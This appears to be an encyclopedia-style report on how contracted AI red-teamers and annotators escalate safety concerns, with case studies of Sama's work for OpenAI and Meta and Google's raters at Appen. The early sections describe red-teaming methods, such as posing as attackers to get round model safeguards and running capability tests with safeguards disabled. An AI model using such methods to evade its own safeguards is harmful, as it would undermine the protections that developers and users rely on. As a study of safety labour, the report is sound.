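# Reporting of safety concerns by contracted red-teamers and data annotators at AI labs

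## Who the contracted workers are and where a safety concern can go

Contracted red-teamers and data annotators test, rate or label artificial intelligence models without being employees of the developer, the company that builds the models. The developer is the client and usually buys the work from a vendor, an outside firm that employs or engages the workers, though developers also hire some people directly. These workers read model output for hours at a time, and some find safety problems, such as an answer that could injure a user or a test that could damage a stranger's computers. Who pays them and whom they can contact strongly affect what they do next and what happens to them and their report.

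A safety concern here means a worker's belief that a model, its training or its testing could harm users, third parties or the public. Complaints about pay and hours are separate, although a worker may raise both in the same message.

### The work

Labelling means marking raw material so that a program can learn from it, for example by identifying a tumour in a scan, the sentiment of a sentence or a siren in a recording. Rating is the form of annotation most closely tied to chatbots. An annotator (or rater) reads two answers to the same question, picks the better one and explains the choice. The developer typically trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters check tone, ethical norms and harm as well as accuracy, according to Oxford Economics'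 *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025).

Some of the newer work looks more like writing an exam. Katya (a pseudonym), a content marketer who lost work to automation, joined a project run by the vendor Mercor. Several hundred people on the project wrote questions a user might ask, composed an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. One task took hours. Her account comes from a feature in The Verge, which Longreads credits to Josh Dzieza. 凤凰网 published it in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

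A red-teamer tries to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) breaks the job into steps. The worker takes on the persona of an attacker, such as a harasser or a trafficker, invents a plan that person would use to get round the safeguards, and judges the output for harm. Sometimes the persona is innocent, such as a user with a history of eating disorders who wants diet advice. The essay is the main treatment of red-teaming as a kind of labour, and it plainly acknowledges its limits. It includes no original fieldwork, all four authors work at Microsoft Research, and they complain that outsiders get little chance to study commercial red teams.

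Dangerous-capability tests are a more specialised job. The tester builds a closed computing environment, gives the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a mock company network, and measures how far it gets. Testers may run the tests with the model's safeguards switched off, since the aim is to learn what the model can do, even if it would normally refuse.

### Four working arrangements

Some contracted workers are employees of a vendor. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the Dutch research centre SOMO, lists Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama among the outsourcing firms that typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service to a client. These workers may still work in the client's systems. A former Sama worker in Nairobi told Arends, for *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (2026), that everything she did for Meta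 ran on Meta's software and that Sama's own tools only tracked her time. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies raters to Google, took on part of its workforce through staffing agencies. A rater hired this way has an agency, a vendor and the vendor's parent company between herself and the developer.

Platform workers are self-employed. They sign up to a website and accept tasks or short projects, and the work can disappear overnight. Silva includes Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI in this group, and describes platforms that pay by the task, and only if the client approves the result. Katya's managers on a Mercor project called the buyer "the client" and never told her whose model she was training. Mercor suspended the project two days after she began and cancelled it some days later.

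Developers also recruit individual experts, such as chemists, disinformation specialists and security researchers. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI sought help from more than 50 experts, mostly with backgrounds in cybersecurity or in trust and safety (policing harmful content). Gillespie and colleagues remark that developers often reward such people with reputation, free use of the model or job prospects instead of money. These experts deal directly with the developer's staff rather than through a vendor, and they have no colleagues on the project unless the developer introduces them.

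The last arrangement is the evaluation firm, an organisation that specialises in testing AI systems. Gillespie and colleagues mention small security companies, such as Mindgard and HiddenLayer, that developers without their own red team may turn to. Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do unaided, work with the largest developers. Their staff have salaries, technical training and often a named contact at the developer. A few are embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents.

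These categories overlap. For one study, Anthropic used several hundred untrained crowdworkers from platforms as red-teamers, asking them, in its words, to "make the AI behave badly".

### How many people, and how many vendors

Nobody has a full count of contracted red-teamers and data annotators. Oxford Economics estimates that data annotation in the United States supported earning opportunities for nearly 200,000 people in 2024, plus 9,000 full-time jobs. It adjusted the larger number for people who work on several platforms at once, but it built that number from Scale AI's data and its own estimate of the market's size. Scale AI paid for the study, as The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025) points out. The estimate also includes people who label images for self-driving cars and hospitals, few of whom work with chatbot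 answers.

Vendors' worker counts depend heavily on how they define a worker. Mercor reports about 30,000 professionals at work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网, while its chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims a network of more than 100,000. A registered expert with no current tasks is included in the network figure but not the weekly one. The rival firm Surge AI counts its gig workers in the hundreds of thousands. The Foody and Surge figures both come from Fast Company by way of Dagens PS, in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. On the buyers' side, Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimated in May 2025 that Google relied on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. GlobalLogic had about 1,400 of them, down from 1,800 in January.

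Evidence on the worldwide workforce is thinner. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, calls the workforce vast and hidden, and it is hard to be much more precise with confidence. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* gives a much larger number, 154 to 435 million people, but it counts online gig workers of every sort. The sociologist Casilli (2023), in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, explains that the range covers freelancing as well as micro-tasks, so it includes translators and web designers who have never labelled data.

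Silva found almost 500 companies active in AI data collection and labelling in Crunchbase, a business database. She linked at least 30 to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. She worked from public material and says her map of vendors is probably incomplete, because Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among her five companies, although Dagens PS lists both as customers of Surge AI. None of these figures separates red-teamers or evaluation-firm staff from other workers.

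### One concern and the routes open to it

In a hypothetical case, Ana is a rater with a vendor, working on a chatbot she knows only by a code name. In one conversation, a user writes that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has a bad headache. The model recommends a large dose of ibuprofen. Ana happens to know that combining the two drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding.

Ana gives the answer the lowest score, as her job requires, but she has not yet reported it. Her score joins thousands of others in a batch of training data, where it can help train the model without anyone reading it. That may well be enough. But the conversation looks like one with a real user, so the model may already be giving this advice to the public. Ana therefore wants to escalate the matter, which means passing it up to a person with some authority.

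*I Work in Hollywood. Everyone Who Used to Make TV Is Now Secretly Training AI* is a first-person account of grading a chatbot's replies to troubled people on a scale of 1 to 5 and typing a justification for each grade. Some replies confidently diagnosed the user with autism or the user's father with bipolar disorder.

Ana has up to seven places to go.

1. The task flag. Suppose that her work tool has a button for problem items and a comment box. Whoever configured the tool, vendor or developer, chose the categories and decided who reads the comments. If the choices are "broken task" and "offensive content", a dangerous drug combination fits neither. The flag may sit unread, and Ana may never find out. Gillespie and colleagues note something similar about the thumbs-down button that ChatGPT offers its users: how the feedback gets back to the designers is not evident. Writing a careful comment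 also takes time, and a task timer may be running.

2. The team lead. This is a person, at least, and can answer the same day. Team leads work for the vendor and mostly settle questions about the guidelines, so the likely reply is that Ana should score the answer low and move on. By the rules of the project that reply is correct. It also ends the matter. On the Hollywood writer's project a 22-year-old recent graduate managed about ten team leaders and data managers, and held office hours on Zoom every day. Workers there had a place to raise a doubt, though it is hard to imagine who in the meeting could have assessed a clinical one.

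3. The vendor's management. An account manager decides whether the client hears about it. Silva found that a single client can account for between 14 and 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, which gives a manager cause to avoid looking troublesome. Good data is also what the vendor sells, and a sharp-eyed rater is an advertisement for it. Silva's figures establish the dependence. They do not show that any vendor sat on a safety report.

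4. The developer's project staff. These are the first people on the route who know what the model is, whether the public can use it and whether a fix is already under way. They control what happens from here. By the time the concern arrives, though, it may have shrunk to one line in a weekly quality summary ("some medical inaccuracies"), and the staff who buy data are not necessarily the staff who decide on releases.

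5. The developer's hotline. Large companies commonly run a confidential line for reports of misconduct, and some open it to suppliers' workers. Ana would first have to know which company to call. The compliance officers who run such a line expect fraud, bribery or harassment, and may have no procedure for a chatbot's bad answer.

6. A regulator. With this step the concern becomes an external report, one made to somebody outside both vendor and developer, and neither company controls what follows. The official who opens it needs legal authority over the product and enough evidence to act on. Ana cannot name the product. If she kept a screenshot she may have broken her non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids her to share specified information, and the legal protection open to her varies with the country and with her employment status.

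7. The press. Here an editor decides. One bad answer rarely makes a story; a pattern with documents and several witnesses might. Most of the workers in Dzieza's feature asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation, meaning dismissal, loss of work or some other punishment for having spoken.

Ana doesn't have to take these in order, and other workers start elsewhere. An expert hired directly by the developer starts with the project staff. An evaluator at a specialist firm can also contact them directly, but writes on behalf of an employer whose contract may determine who is allowed to see the findings. A platform worker may find that both the project and the team lead are gone.

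### Concerns about the model, the instructions and the test

Ana's concern is about the model's behaviour, which is the easiest kind to report because the system of scores and flags exists to collect bad answers. But her observation looks like every other low score, so its urgency may go unnoticed.

In a variant of this case, the model gives the same advice, but the guidelines tell raters to judge tone and fluency, not accuracy. A rater who follows them correctly gives full marks to a dangerous answer that is warm and well written, and training pushes the model towards more answers like it. Here the fault is in the instructions. Faults in the data belong in the same category, for example a set of training conversations that contains identifiable patients' records. It is harder to find someone to take such a concern to, because the client probably wrote or approved the guidelines, so the rater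 is telling the client, through the vendor, that it made a mistake. There may also be an innocent explanation that the rater cannot see, such as another team, perhaps of doctors, scoring the same answers for accuracy.

Some safety concerns are about the test set-up rather than any single answer. Suppose that a tester is measuring whether a model can break into a mock network, and notices that the supposedly closed environment has a working connection to the internet. This puts outsiders who do not know about the test at risk, and the harm could happen within hours. Giving the model a low score does not remove the risk. Somebody has to stop the run, and the tester may not have the authority. The fault may also be her employer's, in which case the employer has to admit it to a client.

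### What contracted workers see and what they lack

Outside workers have some advantages in noticing problems. Hundreds of people reading conversations all day will see rare failures that a small internal team misses. They also have different knowledge from the internal team. In the Oxford Economics survey of 914 American annotators on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, 84 per cent held at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the US workforce, and 35 per cent spoke more than one language besides their main one. Scale AI's part in the study calls for some caution, but Mercor's advertisements for doctors and lawyers also suggest that outside workers bring specialist knowledge.

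Gillespie and colleagues instead ask what employees overlook. Red-teamers on a developer's own staff may have little training in languages, history, law or ethics, and the company's incentives do not reward them for acquiring it. They compare this with social media, where platforms that began by having their own engineers judge harmful posts often underestimated what women and minorities faced. By this argument, a rater in Nairobi or Manila might recognise a threat or a slur that an engineer in San Francisco would miss. The analogy is plausible, but the essay does not measure how often it holds for AI models.

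However, outside workers often do not learn whom they are labelling for or why, as Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes. Katya's second Mercor project had her evaluate conversations that seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. She could judge whether a reply was apt, but not whether the model was on sale, in a trial or already withdrawn. Ana likewise cannot tell from the words on her screen whether the dangerous answer came from a product with millions of users, a version the developer abandoned a month ago, or one it deliberately trained to be unsafe so that it had something to test against.

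So a contracted worker can judge a model's answer correctly but overestimate or underestimate the danger. That is a fair reason for a manager to discount a rater's alarm, but a better reason for the developer to reply to her, since two lines about the model's status would settle most of the uncertainty. The developer can usually write them without naming the product.

### Voice, exit, silence and neglect

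Researchers still describe choices like Ana's in terms taken from the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) asks what people do when a firm or organisation they depend on gets worse. Some leave (exit), and others complain to someone who could put things right (voice). Hirschman treats loyalty as an attachment that delays exit and so gives voice time to work, although a loyal member may also just wait quietly for things to improve. Exit is easy where alternatives are plentiful, but management learns from it only that something is wrong, whereas people who complain can explain the problem. Hirschman also observed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics.

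In the 1980s the psychologist Caryl Rusbult, the management scholar Dan Farrell and their colleagues added neglect, which means staying but letting effort and attention lapse.

For Ana, voice means using any of the seven routes. Exit might mean skipping the conversation or leaving the project. On a platform, this barely affects the vendor because another worker picks up the task, and the developer never learns that someone walked away from it or why. Silence means giving the low score and going on to the next item. She may do this out of fear, or because she reasonably believes that the score is sufficient or that someone else has flagged the problem. Neglect is the worst of the four for the developer. A rater who no longer believes that anybody reads her comments may also stop reading the answers closely, and her careless scores go into the training data, where they look the same as careful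 ones.

Hirschman's scheme needs some adapting to fit this workforce. His members belong to one organisation, whereas a vendor's employee may feel attached to the vendor, the client, both or neither. He also assumes that the organisation stays in place while its members decide what to do. But Katya's first project ended two days after she joined it, too soon for loyalty to form or for a complaint to have any effect.

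### Which concerns reach the public record

Published cases heavily over-represent concerns that became public. The press is unlikely to hear about a flag that an engineer reads and acts on the next day, or one that sits unopened for a year. A case usually comes to light because a worker went to a journalist, a union or a court, which tends to happen after the internal routes have failed. Workers do this more readily when they have already lost the job or when a pay dispute has brought in organisers and reporters. Cases at famous developers also attract more coverage. Accounts published by developers have a different bias, because the company chooses the incident and writes the account.

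Even the companies may not know how often contracted workers raise safety concerns or how often developers act on them. Gillespie and colleagues observe that it is unclear how many of the problems found by red teams have been fixed. Surveys of annotators do not supply these figures because they were designed to study other things. Oxford Economics studied who annotators are, why they do the work and what they hope to do next. The Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 about working conditions, in a study published by CWA, the union's parent organisation. A researcher would need the flags and tickets held by the vendors and developers to estimate either figure.

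## Sama's workers in Nairobi: OpenAI in 2022 and Meta in 2026

Sama is an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco. Until 2026 it had a large workforce in Nairobi that labelled data for American technology companies. Concerns raised by these workers had serious consequences twice in four years. According to Sama, its East Africa team objected in February 2022 to images that OpenAI had asked for, and its executives stopped the work. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers published what Sama annotators had told them about recordings from Meta's smart glasses. Seven weeks later Sama announced 1,108 redundancies.

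### OpenAI's text contracts

Late in 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to label text passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a program to recognise such text, then built it into ChatGPT as a filter. Perrigo (2023) reported these details for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the roughly three dozen employees on the project. All four spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods.

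The four Sama employees who spoke to TIME mostly described their own working conditions, and Sama disputed much of what they said. Three said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work. TIME calculated that workers took home between $1.32 and $2 of that, while Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. The four employees said counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful, but Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty. OpenAI therefore seems to have relied on Sama for information about the Nairobi office, and it might well have relied on Sama to hear about an annotator's doubts too.

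Annotators had some contact with OpenAI's staff. In early March 2022, one annotator asked OpenAI's researchers how to label an ambiguous passage. The document that records her question contains no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. Her question was about the guidelines, not a safety concern, but an annotator with a safety concern could perhaps have used the same channel.

### The image pilot

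In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for a separate OpenAI project, collecting sexual and violent images. OpenAI did not tell TIME what the images were for, saying only that labelling harmful images was a necessary step in making its tools safer. Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images, and OpenAI paid $787.50 for them. According to a billing document that Perrigo reviewed, some of the images belonged to a category, coded C4 by OpenAI, that is illegal in the United States.

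Sama told TIME that its agreement with OpenAI did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering illegal categories only after the work had begun. Sama said its East Africa team "raised concerns to our executives right away". Sama immediately ended the pilot and gave notice that it would cancel all its other OpenAI projects. It also reviewed how it had accepted the request and found that the people working with OpenAI had not put it through the proper channels. Sama dismissed staff over this and introduced new vetting rules for sales.

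OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication. It said it had never intended Sama to collect C4 images, did not need them to build its filters, and told Sama so as soon as it heard of the attempt. OpenAI first confirmed that the 1,400 images included C4 material, but said in a follow-up that it had not opened the content and could not confirm whether any C4 images were there. Presumably its initial confirmation relied on the labels attached to the batch.

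OpenAI and Sama agree that Sama raised the problem and that the collecting stopped, but they disagree about whether OpenAI asked for illegal images. Neither company quoted the instructions in full.

It is also unclear who raised the concern, because "the East Africa team" could mean the people gathering the images or their managers. The four employees in TIME's article worked on the text contracts, and none of their quoted remarks is about the images. The episode is good evidence that a concern can get from a regional office to headquarters and produce a decision, but much weaker evidence that an annotator can start that process.

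### Other reasons for leaving OpenAI

Sama's workers heard different explanations for the cancellation at the time. Perrigo's article contains three.

| Who gave the reason | Who heard it | The reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sama's spokesperson | TIME, for its January 2023 article | OpenAI's instructions about illegal images |
| Sama's human resources staff, as one employee remembered it | Workers at a meeting in late February 2022 | Sama did not want to expose its employees to such content again |
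| Managers, as four employees remembered it | Workers on the project | A TIME report of 14 February 2022 about Sama's work for Facebook |

The TIME report of 14 February described Sama employees in Nairobi who moderated distressing content for Facebook, some for as little as $1.50 an hour. Sama's executives in San Francisco spent the following days dealing with the publicity. A Lufthansa subsidiary had its name taken off Sama's website and later stopped doing business with the firm. On 17 February, three days after the report appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues: "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." She gave no reason in the quoted message.

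All three explanations may be true. The illegal categories are a sufficient reason for stopping the image pilot. They explain less well why Sama also gave up the separate text contracts, although a vendor might reasonably leave a client that had sent it such instructions. The bad publicity would explain both decisions. The timing of the East Africa team's concern matters, but Sama gave TIME no date. A concern raised before 14 February may have been enough by itself, while one raised later would have reached executives who already had a strong motive to drop disturbing work. TIME is not neutral either, since one of the explanations attributes Sama's decisions to TIME's own reporting.

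The decision hurt people who may have had no part in the complaint. Most of the three dozen text labellers moved to other projects and lost a bonus of about $70 a month, while the most junior had a basic monthly salary of about $170. Others lost their jobs. One employee recalled telling human resources staff that the work "was a way to provide for our families". Nobody has described this as retaliation, and the dismissals Sama announced were of the people who had let the request through. But an annotator who watched the project close could reasonably conclude that her colleagues may lose part of their income even if a complaint succeeds.

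In January 2023 Sama gave up the rest of its work with sensitive content, including a $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook that supported about 200 jobs. It announced that it would concentrate on computer vision, the kind of work the smart glasses needed. This work involves labelling pictures and video so that software can recognise what is in them.

### What annotators saw through Meta's glasses

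Meta's Ray-Ban glasses take photos and videos, and their AI assistant answers questions about what the wearer is looking at. Human annotators label some of the recordings, especially those the software handles poorly. On 27 February 2026 the newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that many of these annotators worked for Sama in Nairobi. Pixel Envy's *Annotators in Kenya Describe How They Review Sensitive Data* credits the Svenska Dagbladet article to Naipanoi Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom. The reporters spoke to more than 30 Sama employees, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), though not all of them worked on the glasses.

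The annotators described footage from inside people's homes, including bedrooms and bathrooms, and recordings that showed bank cards. Some of the footage was sexual. They suspected that many of the people in it did not know a stranger would watch. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers say Meta Ray-Ban AI glasses expose intimate moments* (2026) quotes one worker from the report: "I don't think they know, because if they knew, they wouldn't be recording." At least one clip exposed the wearer's wife, whom the glasses recorded after he had put them down. The workers' safety concern therefore covered bystanders as well as users.

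So many employees have described such footage that it is hard to doubt it reached Nairobi. An annotator using the pseudonym Kamau, who later lost his job, confirmed it in an interview with the Spanish newspaper Diario de León, *La cara oculta de la IA de Meta*, but said the reports had exaggerated.

Meta did not deny that people review recordings, and its privacy policy mentions human review. It declined to answer the newspapers' detailed questions and referred them to that policy and its terms of service, according to Qazinform's *How private data from Meta smart glasses may end up in Kenya*. Meta later said that it filters what contractors see, for example by blurring faces, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors*, but Tech-ish's *Meta Ray-Ban AI Glasses under scrutiny* (2026) describes the footage as unanonymised. Both could be right if the filter sometimes fails.

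The reporters could find out things that an annotator could not. An annotator in Nairobi could see that a person on the screen seemed unaware of being recorded, but could not check what the shop had told the buyer. The reporters asked shop staff in Europe what happens to the recordings and got inconsistent answers. They examined the glasses' network traffic and found signs of regular contact with Meta's servers in Sweden and Denmark whenever someone used the AI features. The Decoder points out that wearers cannot switch this processing off. The newspapers also consulted lawyers, including Kleanthi Sardeli of the Vienna privacy group noyb, who told them that users effectively lose control of their material once it has gone into a model.

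### Tracking at the Nairobi office

Arends published the most detailed description of the workplace, from Grace (also a pseudonym), who had worked for Sama for over ten years. On the night shift, she arrived at 10 p.m., checked in with a biometric scan and turned on Zoho, which Sama used to record attendance. Meta's own software ran alongside Zoho until she logged off at 6 a.m., recording everything from bathroom breaks to daily output.

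Grace is the only source for this account of Meta's tracking, and neither company replied when Arends asked for comment. If she is right, Meta closely tracked individual workers it did not employ. Such monitoring may make workers wary of raising concerns.

Workers had other reasons for caution. Sama required them to sign strict confidentiality agreements and barred recording devices from the rooms where they reviewed footage. One worker told the Swedish reporters that people who ask questions "are gone", according to Tech-ish. Sama provided on-site counsellors, and workers troubled by the footage might have gone to them first, but Grace did not trust the counsellors because she saw them having lunch with senior management.

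Fairwork, a University of Oxford project that rates companies on how they treat workers, first assessed Sama in 2023 at the firm's invitation. A follow-up assessment of the office (Fairwork, 2025) appeared in December, two months before the Swedish report. Fairwork's principles set minimum standards for matters such as pay and contracts, so its assessors' job did not include checking whether the people in a client's footage had agreed to appear in it.

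### From the empty queues to the redundancies

Grace told Arends that Meta reacted within hours. She said that around midnight on the day of publication it "had cleared all the queues", so no tasks reached the Nairobi office. The exact timing comes from her account alone, but Meta itself said it paused its work with Sama while it looked into the claims, and Kamau also recalled a suspension followed by the end of the contract.

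Sama then searched for the sources. "They were like, if we find you, we are going to deal with you," Grace said. Sims also reports, in *Meta contractor fires 1,100 AI trainers*, that Sama tried to identify the whistleblowers and tightened security, while employees sat through shifts with nothing to do. He does not name those employees or say how many there were, so it is impossible to tell how far his report independently supports Grace's account. Only Grace reports the threat. Nobody has publicly identified a worker whom Sama caught and punished for speaking to the newspapers.

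On 16 April Sama announced that it was laying off 1,108 people in Nairobi. Meta had formally notified Sama that it was ending a major contract, and Sama had tried and failed to keep the work, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). Sama said that it was following Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which governs redundancy, and would offer counselling and help with the transition. The workers had six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. The layoffs also included people who did not work on the cancelled contract. In a statement quoted in TechMoran's *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi*, Sama said only that "a significant number" of the 1,108 worked on it.

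Meta said it ended the contract because Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that it had never received any indication that its work was substandard. Grace said that "they", apparently her managers, blamed the Swedish report for Meta's decision. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) speculates that Meta wanted distance from Kenya's regulators and courts.

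Kamau said that Sama had told staff it would replace their annual contracts with contracts of one or two months from 2026, and that many colleagues had failed to get a renewal since January. If so, jobs at Sama were becoming less secure before the newspapers published anything. Meta may already have been reducing the work, although Kamau does not claim to know why the contracts became shorter.

Even so, the Swedish report very probably played a part in Meta's decision. Meta said it paused the work because of the workers' claims, and it never resumed the contract. It may have ended the contract because it found that Sama had mishandled users' private footage, which would be a response to the concern, or because it objected to the leak, which would look more like retaliation. The decision affected more than 1,000 people, though little more than 30 had talked to the reporters. Meta reportedly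 cited unspecified "standards", which is compatible with either reason.

### Regulators, courts and the end of Sama

Regulators and other organisations in Kenya and abroad responded to the report. On 31 March Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed that the office had opened an investigation into the glasses on its own initiative, and more than 150 organisations signed a letter in support, according to HapaKenya. The Next Web reports that a British regulator also opened an investigation and that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, issued an advisory.

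Customers in the United States filed a federal lawsuit against Meta, which Gioino (2026) covered in late March in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*. The plaintiffs challenge Meta's claims that it designed the glasses for privacy and that users control their data. By September, they had amended the complaint to include people who never bought the glasses but were recorded by someone wearing them, as Fortune (2026) reported. The annotators had described harm to such bystanders from the start. None of this coverage reports a regulator's finding or a court judgment against Meta over the glasses.

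Meta and Sama had been in court with former moderators since 2022, according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook content for Sama, sued both companies, alleging human trafficking, poor mental health support and union busting. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, calls this "the whistleblower case" in an overview of three Kenyan lawsuits involving Meta, although Motaung's allegations are mainly about the treatment of workers rather than product safety.

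In November 2026 Sama told its creditors in a letter that it was winding down and liquidating its assets, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). Sama cited lawsuits, though losing the Meta contract probably also hurt the company.

### Why one concern went up and the other went out

The annotators who spoke about the glasses may not have sought out a journalist. *Avslöjandet gav eko över hela världen* (Wiklander, 2026), an article in a Swedish magazine on investigative journalism, reports that the Swedish reporters had travelled to Kenya to investigate something else and came upon the glasses story there. The story therefore reached the press partly by accident. If the reporters had not made the trip, the workers might have kept silent and the case would have remained unknown.

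Still, Sama had good reason to pass concerns along more readily in 2022. The image request put the company itself at risk of prosecution for gathering illegal images, so its executives' interests matched those of anyone who complained. In the glasses case, the harm fell on Meta's customers and their families, and Sama was doing the work Meta had hired it to do. A manager could respond to an annotator's doubts by pointing out that the privacy policy mentioned human review.

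Sama's executives could also act on principle more easily with OpenAI than with Meta because OpenAI was the smaller client. OpenAI's contracts were worth at most $200,000, and about three dozen people worked on them. Sama never disclosed the value of the Meta contract, but losing it led to 1,108 redundancies. That fits Silva's finding that vendors can depend heavily on a single client.

Sama could also stop collecting images on its own authority, whereas only Meta could change what the glasses recorded and sent to Nairobi. Meta presumably knew much of this already, since the footage passed through its software. The wearers, bystanders and regulators did not know. An internal report may be the wrong way to raise such a concern, even when the channel works, because the developer already has the information and has chosen the practice.

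The workers said the reason was fear, and the warning about asking questions supports that explanation. But it is not known whether any of the annotators first went to a team lead, Sama's management or Meta. The internal route may have failed, or the annotators may have distrusted it or never thought of using it for such a concern. Kamau believed that one or more former workers had passed confidential information to the media. People whose contracts had lapsed in January would have had less to lose, though TechCabal describes the reporters' sources as both current and former employees.

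The contrast between the two cases doesn't establish that complaining internally is safe or that talking to the press leads to job losses. Text labellers lost income in 2022 after an internal complaint, and Sama's contracts were already getting shorter in 2026 before anyone read about the glasses. The cases also differed in client, type of data, amount of money and perhaps the seniority of the people who complained, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of how workers raised their concerns, even though the vendor was the same. Sama described the 2022 complaint only when TIME was already asking about the contracts, so that complaint didn't become public through the vendor's own channels either.

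The East Africa team's messages from February 2022, with their dates, and any flags that annotators attached to footage from the glasses would reduce the uncertainty. Meta may hold some of the flags. The rest would be in Sama's files, if they survive the liquidation.

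## Google's raters at Appen and GlobalLogic, 2023 to 2025

The people who rated answers for Google's chatbot Bard, which became Gemini in 2024, complained mostly about low pay, short deadlines and having nobody to ask, whereas Sama's annotators were troubled by the images and recordings they reviewed. Some of Google's raters added that their working conditions would make the chatbot dangerous. In 2023 the Australian data firm Appen dismissed six of the raters and took them back within a month. In 2025 GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, dismissed at least three people during a union campaign. The workers and their union accuse both vendors of retaliation. It is less clear whether anyone lost a job over a safety concern, because workers often complained about the work and warned about the product in the same sentence.

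### Rating Bard's answers in early 2023

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to put similar technology into its own products, and in May 2023 it opened Bard to users in 180 countries and territories. Thousands of people at Appen, Accenture and other vendors checked Bard's answers, some for as little as $14 an hour. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) is based on the accounts of six of these workers and the written instructions they were given.

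The time allowed to audit an answer could be as short as three minutes. Raters without specialist training assessed answers about medicine doses and state laws, and one example in the instructions concerned evidence for the correct dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The guidelines told raters to watch for harmful or misleading content, but also that a quick web search was enough and that judging helpfulness did not require a rigorous fact check. In another example, an answer about Michael Jackson gave the wrong year for the film *Moonwalker*, and the guidelines classed the mistake as minor. A wrong dose can look just as minor, and a rater with three minutes and no medical training may not recognize that it is more serious.

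Google told a reporter in reply that some of the workers worried about accuracy may have been rating something else, such as tone or presentation. It said that ratings did not directly affect the model's output and that it had other ways of promoting accuracy. A rater like Ana, in the earlier example, could not have worked this out. The raters said that Google had never communicated with them directly about the AI work, that they did not know where the answers came from or where their feedback went, and that a comment box on each task was their only way to reach the company.

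Google's explanation also only partly addresses the concern. Even if it used the ratings to measure Bard and not to train it, hurried ratings could still have misled Google about how often Bard made mistakes.

Accenture briefly moved people who wrote sample answers for Bard onto obscene and graphic prompts. After one worker complained to human resources, the project ended abruptly for the American team, while some of their counterparts in Manila kept working on Bard. Alba does not report whether the complaint caused the decision, or whether the Manila writers took over the obscene prompts. If they did, the American team was spared work that then fell to people with less power to refuse it.

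### The letter to the Senate

Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker in North Carolina, had been a rater for Google for about ten years. With help from other members of the Alphabet Workers Union, he wrote to a Senate subcommittee that was about to hold a hearing on AI. He warned that the speed at which raters had to review content could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. This was an external report because it went to a body outside both Appen and Google.

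The letter is dated 15 May 2023, the day before the hearing. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Nobody from Google testified, nor did any rater. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, put Stackhouse's letter into the record. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the printed record, lists it as the last item, on page 1481.

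### Six dismissals and a reinstatement

On 31 May Appen notified Stackhouse and five other raters that it had eliminated their positions "due to business conditions". Minutes earlier the six had received an unsigned copy of a non-disclosure agreement, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023).

Appen's stated reason is hard to believe. The raters told Alba that they had just received several emails offering bonuses for working longer hours on AI products. Michelle Curtis, another of the six, said that Appen was "screaming out to hire new workers". A large vendor can cut jobs on one project while it recruits for another. But Appen did not respond to Alba's requests for comment, so it has never publicly explained which conditions it meant.

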